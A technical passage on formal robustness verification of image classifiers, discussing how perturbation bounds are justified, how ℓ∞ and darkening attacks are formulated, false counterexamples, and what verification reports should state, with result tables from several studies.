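Their largest test network has 500 ReLU units and recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At a disturbance limit of 0.001, their tool TwoSafe proved both versions at every threshold tested, from 60 to 99 per cent. At 0.01 the results were mixed:

| Confidence threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
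|---|---|---|
| 60% | Out of memory | Violated |
| 70% | Out of memory | Timeout |
| 80% | Timeout | Timeout |
| 90% | Timeout | Verified |
| 99% | Verified | Verified |

The critical bound for the symmetric version is therefore between 0.001 and 0.01 at a threshold of 60 per cent, and at least 0.01 at 90 per cent. Athavale and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, which had been tested only on networks with up to 15 ReLU units and ran out of memory on this network. None of their four test networks classifies images, so their method remains untested on pixels.

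## Choosing a bound and stating what it proves

A critical bound shows how strong a perturbation a network can withstand on one image, but not how strong a perturbation it will encounter in use. That has to be determined from information outside the network. People who specify properties have justified their bounds by what a viewer can see, which changes leave the image in its true class, sensor noise, an attacker's capabilities, and the bounds used in earlier papers. These justifications can lead to very different bounds for the same classifier.

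### Grounds for a bound

A common argument for a small ℓ∞ limit is that a person would not notice the change. This makes sense where an operator checks the images, because a visible change might alert the operator before the network's mistake does harm. In trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected few of the faintest perturbations and far more of the strong ones. The results suggest that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

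The size at which a perturbation becomes visible depends on the images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines networks that read marks on ballots, and in its sample images changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible, while changes of 16/255 were noticeable. A bound based on visibility therefore needs to be tested on the kind of image the classifier will receive. Such a bound also assumes that a person will see the images. If a system classifies them without human review, an attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation faint.

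The limit can be looser if the image only has to keep its true class. A stop sign photographed at dusk looks different from one photographed at noon, but it is still a stop sign. This criterion suits the purpose of a classifier better than visibility does. However, no formula gives the true class, so people have to judge it, and they can look at only a few of the infinitely many images in an input set. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes one way to organise such judgements, in which participants rate real images and images altered by colour changes or by diffusion models, a type of image generator. The two groups count as equivalent if their average ratings differ by less than 0.2, and 50 participants per experiment were enough for stable averages. Such a study can support a choice of limit, but it cannot guarantee that every image within the limit keeps its class.

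For accidental disturbances, an engineer can photograph the same scene repeatedly and measure how much each pixel varies. These measurements do not supply a maximum, because sensor noise is usually modelled as a bell curve, which has none. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and affects each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image independently. A limit of 4 levels covers any single value 99.994 per cent of the time, yet about 18 per cent of photographs have at least one value outside it. A limit of 5 levels reduces that share to about 0.2 per cent. The engineer has to choose what share of photographs the property may leave out and should report it.

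A box built from noise measurements is also a stricter test than the noise itself, because it includes images in which every pixel errs in the direction that harms the classifier most. Independent noise will practically never produce such an image. Stating a limit in physical units does not make it realistic. For example, the camera shift in the MetaRoom benchmark is 0.00001 m, only a hundredth of a millimetre.

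Assumptions about an attacker can determine the formula for a bound as well as its numerical value. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels by any amount, someone with a lamp controls one coefficient, and someone who can edit the image file can change everything. These assumptions may be wrong. Any ℓ∞ limit is also hard to justify for the person editing the file, since nothing prevents a change of 9/255 if 8/255 fails.

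Many papers choose a limit by custom. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 the most common case for the CIFAR photographs. A shared limit lets readers compare results, but it gives them little information about any particular application. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats its main comparison at 8/255. The overall pattern stayed the same, although the networks trained to resist attack became slightly less accurate. Repeating an analysis at a second limit takes little extra work and helps show whether a conclusion depends on the first.

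Some benchmark limits reflect how hard the proposers want the problem to be. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP 2026 power-grid benchmark whose proposers adjusted the perturbation size according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This is a sensible way to test verifiers, but it provides no evidence about the disturbances a real grid will face.

An unnecessarily large limit can also make the network worse, because training for certified robustness aims at a particular limit. Ladner and colleagues' report gives results for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each tested at the limit it was trained for:

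| Limit | Accuracy on clean images | Correct and verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Targeting the larger bound, 8/255, came with a loss of 26 percentage points in accuracy on unperturbed images. That loss may be worthwhile if perturbations of that size will occur, but it is a large one to accept just to follow convention.

### The same number under another formula

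Whatever the grounds for a limit, its number means nothing without the formula. The experiments that Tran and colleagues published with ImageStars in 2020 are a good example. Their "brightening attack" in fact darkens the image. Every pixel with a value x of at least d, on a scale from 0 to 255, takes a new value x′ with

0 ≤ x′ ≤ δ · x.

The threshold d determines which pixels change, and δ limits how bright they may be afterwards. At δ = 0.01, a white pixel drops from 255 to between 0 and 2.55, a loss of at least 99 per cent. Stuart and Duggirala's darkening of scans also limits the brightness that remains rather than the brightness lost.

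Tran and colleagues trained three digit classifiers, with accuracies of 98, 99.7 and 99.9 per cent, and attacked 100 correctly classified digits. They compared their approximate ImageStar method with their own implementation of a polytope method, which encloses each unit's output between straight lines. Each cell gives the percentage of digits proved robust by the polytope method and then by ImageStars. A dash means the polytope method ran out of memory.

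| Network | d | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 86 / 87 | 84 / 87 | 83 / 87 |
| Small | 245 | 77 / 78 | 72 / 78 | 70 / 77 |
| Small | 240 | 72 / 73 | 67 / 72 | 65 / 71 |
| Medium | 250 | 86 / 99 | 73 / 99 | 65 / 99 |
| Medium | 245 | 74 / 95 | 58 / 95 | 46 / 95 |
| Medium | 240 | 69 / 90 | 49 / 89 | 38 / 88 |
| Large | 250 | 90 / 99 | 83 / 99 | – / 99 |
| Large | 245 | 91 / 100 | 75 / 100 | – / 100 |
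| Large | 240 | 81 / 99 | – / 99 | – / 99 |

Tripling δ hardly affects the ImageStar results. It raises the highest value a white pixel can keep from about 1.3 to 3.8, but the pixel loses more than 250 levels either way. The threshold matters more on the small and medium networks, because lowering it from 250 to 240 raises the number of blackened pixels per digit from about 15 to 25.

For a fixed d, the sets are nested, so the true share of robust digits cannot rise as δ grows. Sets with different thresholds are not nested, because a pixel of 247 keeps its value when d is 250 but must turn almost black when d is 245. The rise from 99 to 100 per cent on the large network is therefore not a contradiction, even though the attack with the lower threshold changes more pixels.

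The choice of method can matter more than the choice of limit. With d = 240 and δ = 0.015, the polytope method proves 65 digits robust for the small network and 38 for the medium one, which makes the small network look more robust. ImageStars prove 71 and 88, which reverses the order. Each number is only a lower bound on how many digits are robust, so neither method shows which network is more robust.

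If only 8-bit images matter, some of these sets are also small enough to test without a verifier. At δ = 0.005, an attacked pixel can take only the whole-number values 0 and 1. A digit with 15 attacked pixels therefore has 2^15, or 32,768, possible images, and a computer could run the network on all of them.

### Sets a ten-millionth of an attack wide

Tran and colleagues also tested VGG-16 and VGG-19, two large photograph classifiers, on 20 pictures of bell peppers. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change just large enough to alter the class. Subtracting the original picture from the attacked one gives an attack image, and the input set contains

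original + (l + δ) · attack image, with 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max.

Here l is the strength at which the set begins and δ_max is its width. The strengths were 96, 97 and 98 per cent of the full attack, and the widths were 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. ImageStars verified 17 of the 20 images for VGG-16 at all three strengths. For VGG-19, they verified all 20 at 96 and 97 per cent, and 19 at 98 per cent. The polytope method did about as well.

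A result of "robust at 98 per cent of the attack" covers only a tiny slice of attack strengths near 98 per cent, not everything up to it. If the full attack changes a pixel by 10 grey levels, that pixel varies by only a millionth of a level across a set of width 10⁻⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent such a small step at most brightness values. Running the network once on the picture at 98 per cent strength would have revealed almost as much.

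For one picture, Tran and colleagues checked six attack strengths between 50 and 98.999 per cent. The exact method verified VGG-16 at all six. It verified VGG-19 up to 97 per cent but found a counterexample at 98 per cent, which the network classified as a strawberry. Even with the larger width, the six slices together cover about a millionth of the range between the original and the full attack, so a network could pass all six tests and still fail at 60 per cent.

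Tran and colleagues explained that they used such narrow sets because they believed every method of the time, including their own, could handle large networks only when the input set was small. Tools have improved since then, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN verified all of the competition's VGG-16 properties. But the description of the input set still determines how useful a proof is. A proof over the set from l = 0 to l = 0.97 would have answered the question most readers have.

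### Bounds that are too large

If an input set contains images from two true classes, no classifier can be both robust and correct throughout the set. Suppose people agree that the image (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class 1 and (0.6, 0.4) to class 0. With a limit of 0.05 on each pixel, the boxes around both images contain (0.55, 0.45). A classifier that labeled both original images correctly and was robust on both boxes would have to assign (0.55, 0.45) to both classes. An ℓ∞ limit that applies to every image must therefore be below half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, and it may need to be much lower.

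*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when the bound is too large. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network that is too sensitive, so its answer changes even though the picture's class does not. Invariance-based examples are pictures altered until people see another class, while the network's answer stays the same. If a verified set contains such a picture, the proof guarantees that the network will get it wrong. The paper showed fundamental trade-offs between the two types of example. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), argued that making a network robust to small perturbations can make it more vulnerable to invariance-based examples.

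The same problem affects counterexamples. If the original picture was a 0 but the disturbed one looks like a 6, the verifier will report a violation even when the network answers 6. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images each from MNIST (digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), using three networks per dataset. They judged the counterexamples with a panel of other classifiers, 9 for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted as reasonable if about 30 per cent of the panel chose it, so one picture could have several reasonable labels. They counted a counterexample as false if the tested network had given it a reasonable label.

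| Dataset and limit | Counterexamples | False according to the panel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.03 | 1,348 | 94 | 7.0% |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 1,972 | 96 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 2,231 | 75 | 3.4% |

These totals cover all the networks. The paper's headline figures, 6.9 per cent for MNIST and 1.95 per cent for CIFAR-10, each come from a single network.

The panel was a rough substitute for human judgement. Afzal and colleagues themselves inspected the counterexamples for one MNIST network at a limit of 0.03. They found that 13 of the 48 the panel had called false were genuine, and 44 of the 647 it had called genuine were false. This makes 79 false counterexamples out of 695, or 11.4 per cent, although the paper gives 12.86 per cent. Some errors were predictable, because adversarial examples for one network often fool others, including members of such a panel.

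The share of false counterexamples fell as the limit rose, which suggests that large limits were not the main cause. Between 0.03 and 0.05, the number of false ones stayed almost the same, while the number of genuine ones rose by half. A change of 0.03 is less than 8 grey levels, too little to make most digits look like a different one. Many of the false counterexamples probably come from digits that already looked like two different numbers before any perturbation.

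Afzal and colleagues then changed the output condition to accept any label that the panel considered reasonable for the original picture. If the panel accepts both 1 and 7, a counterexample needs some other class to score at least as high as both. For the inspected network, false counterexamples fell from 79 to 22, but the number of verified images rose only from 294 to 307. For most of the others, the verifier found a different counterexample that was genuine, so the standard property's verdict had usually been right even when its counterexample was false.

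The customary limit may already be too large for some photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the attacked CIFAR-10 images that its best network had misclassified, and they misclassified many of them too. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports showing a lecture audience two pictures altered by at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the network had. This shows that changes within 8/255 can mislead people, but two selected pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence of how often they do.

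A verifier may correctly report a violation of a property that was badly chosen. Showing the counterexample, without the original, to people who do not know which label to expect tests this directly. If they choose the same label as the network, the bound or the reference label needs to change.

### Bounds that are too small

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the opposite risk. They look for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole, and use a verifier to check that the two agree throughout an ℓ∞ ball. If the ball is too small, the circuits are trivial, and if it is too large, it includes unrealistic inputs. They took their radii from earlier verification work or chose them by experiment, then varied them. Of the MNIST circuits found by testing sample inputs, 46 per cent passed verification at a radius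 of 0.005, 19 per cent at 0.01 and none at 0.05. Reporting only one of these radii could have made the sampling method look mediocre or useless.

For a classifier of stored 8-bit images, any ℓ∞ bound below 1/255 (about 0.0039) is trivial, because the original is the only 8-bit image within it.

Limits slightly above this value can be misleading too. Limits of 0.006 and 0.007 both allow each stored pixel to change by at most one grey level, so they cover the same 8-bit images. Yet in Le and Cao's experiment, the average share of images verified fell from 81.6 per cent at 0.006 to 54.3 per cent at 0.007. The whole fall is therefore due to images that an 8-bit file cannot store, or to proofs that took too long.

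A property with a small bound can still be hard to prove. One network in Ladner and colleagues' report classifies small photographs from TinyImageNet with 41.2 per cent accuracy, but the verifier could prove only 27.8 per cent of the test images both correct and robust at 1/255. Each photograph has 12,288 values, and many changes of a single grey level can add up to a large change in the scores.

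The results are therefore a better test of whether a property is trivial. If networks with no special training pass on nearly every image they classify correctly, the property cannot distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. Raising the limit until counterexamples appear shows how far the original limit was below the point where these networks start to fail.

### What a verified result leaves open

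Each proof covers one image, so results on a test set give only an estimate for other images. If a verifier proves the property for 88 of 100 randomly sampled images, the share it can prove among all similar images is probably between 80 and 93 per cent. For 17 of 20, the range is about 64 to 95 per cent. Results on twenty pictures of bell peppers also give very little information about the hundreds of other classes that VGG-16 recognises.

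Other kinds of change may defeat a network that is robust within its pixel limits. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers covered photographs with geometric patterns and asked people and networks to choose among ten classes. Six people averaged more than 93 per cent accuracy at every difficulty level, while several networks often did much worse even at the easy level. With only 25 images per level, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the patterns clearly left the objects recognisable. They also changed pixels by far more than a limit of 8/255 allows. An attacker can choose such a pattern, or a strong colour change of the kind *SCOOTER* examines, because it falls outside the verified set.

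Verification researchers can reply that a narrow proof still rules out every attack in the set it covers, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing gives only an upper limit on robustness, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out, since a stronger attack may turn up later.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a network that got no images right under attack at a limit of 64/255, but 45.3 per cent right at 255/255. True robustness cannot rise when the set of allowed perturbations grows, and a limit of 255/255 allows every possible image, so the correct figure was still zero. The attack had become worse at finding counterexamples that still existed. A sound verifier could have returned "unknown" in these cases, but not "verified".

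The reply is convincing but incomplete. A proof also forces an attacker to use stronger or different changes, which people may notice if they are watching. But the guarantee's value depends on how many of the likely disturbances lie inside the set. A proof for changes of 1/255 is useful against an attacker whose changes must be invisible, but it gives no protection from one who can use a sticker. The case for proving a narrow property is strongest when the report states clearly how narrow it is.

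### What a report must state

The limit stated in a paper can differ from the one its code applied. In 2024, researchers reported that changes of at most 8/255 had broken a defence Fort had helped to develop. Their attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could grow to 160/255. It reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. The researchers acknowledged the mistake. Fort then measured an accuracy of more than 20 per cent under correctly limited attacks, though on a stronger version of the defence. Publishing the counterexamples with the original images makes such errors easy to find, because anyone can subtract one image from the other.

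To check a verification result, a reader needs the following information:

- **Formula:** how the coefficients change each pixel, which image the change starts from, and whether the original is in the set.
- **Units:** grey levels, a scale from 0 to 1, or standardised values. The description of the traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 lists limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 with no unit. They must be grey levels, since a limit of 1 on the other common scale would allow every image.
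- **Pixels affected:** the rule that selects them and how many it selects on average.
- **Reference label:** the true class or the network's own prediction, and what happens to images that the network misclassifies.
- **Verdict counts:** how many images were verified, violated and undecided, and how the researchers chose them.
- **Time limit:** the time allowed per image, with the verifier and the hardware.

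Leaving out undecided cases can make a comparison appear to have a winner when it has none. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks in Ladner and colleagues' report differ only in width. With 1,000 seconds per image at a limit of 2/255, α,β-CROWN verified 66.0 per cent of images for the standard network and timed out on 6.6 per cent. For the wider network, it verified 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent. The share of images on which each network is robust therefore lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the standard network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust. Hadad and colleagues report a limit of 45 seconds per query and timeout rates between 1 and 5 per cent in their main experiments, which allows readers to judge how much the undecided cases matter.

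Tran and colleagues concluded from their digit and VGG experiments that "deep networks seem to be more robust than shallow networks". A version of the digit result that others could check would read:

We tested 100 MNIST digits that all three networks classify correctly. In each digit, every pixel with a value of at least 240 out of 255 (on average 25 of 784 pixels) independently takes any value from 0 to 0.015 times its original value, so white pixels become almost black. The resulting set of images does not include the original digit. We used the true digit as the reference label. The approximate ImageStar method verified 71 digits for the small network, 88 for the medium and 99 for the large, and left 29, 12 and 1 undecided. It did not search for counterexamples. The runs took 119, 2,462 and 1,523 seconds, respectively, on an Intel Core i7-6700 processor.

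The new version gives no time limit because Tran and colleagues report only running times. It also doesn't support a general claim about depth, because it covers only one network of each size, the networks differ in accuracy, and the VGG tests used a different perturbation on different images. A claim about depth would need several networks at each depth, trained with different seeds and tested on the same input sets.
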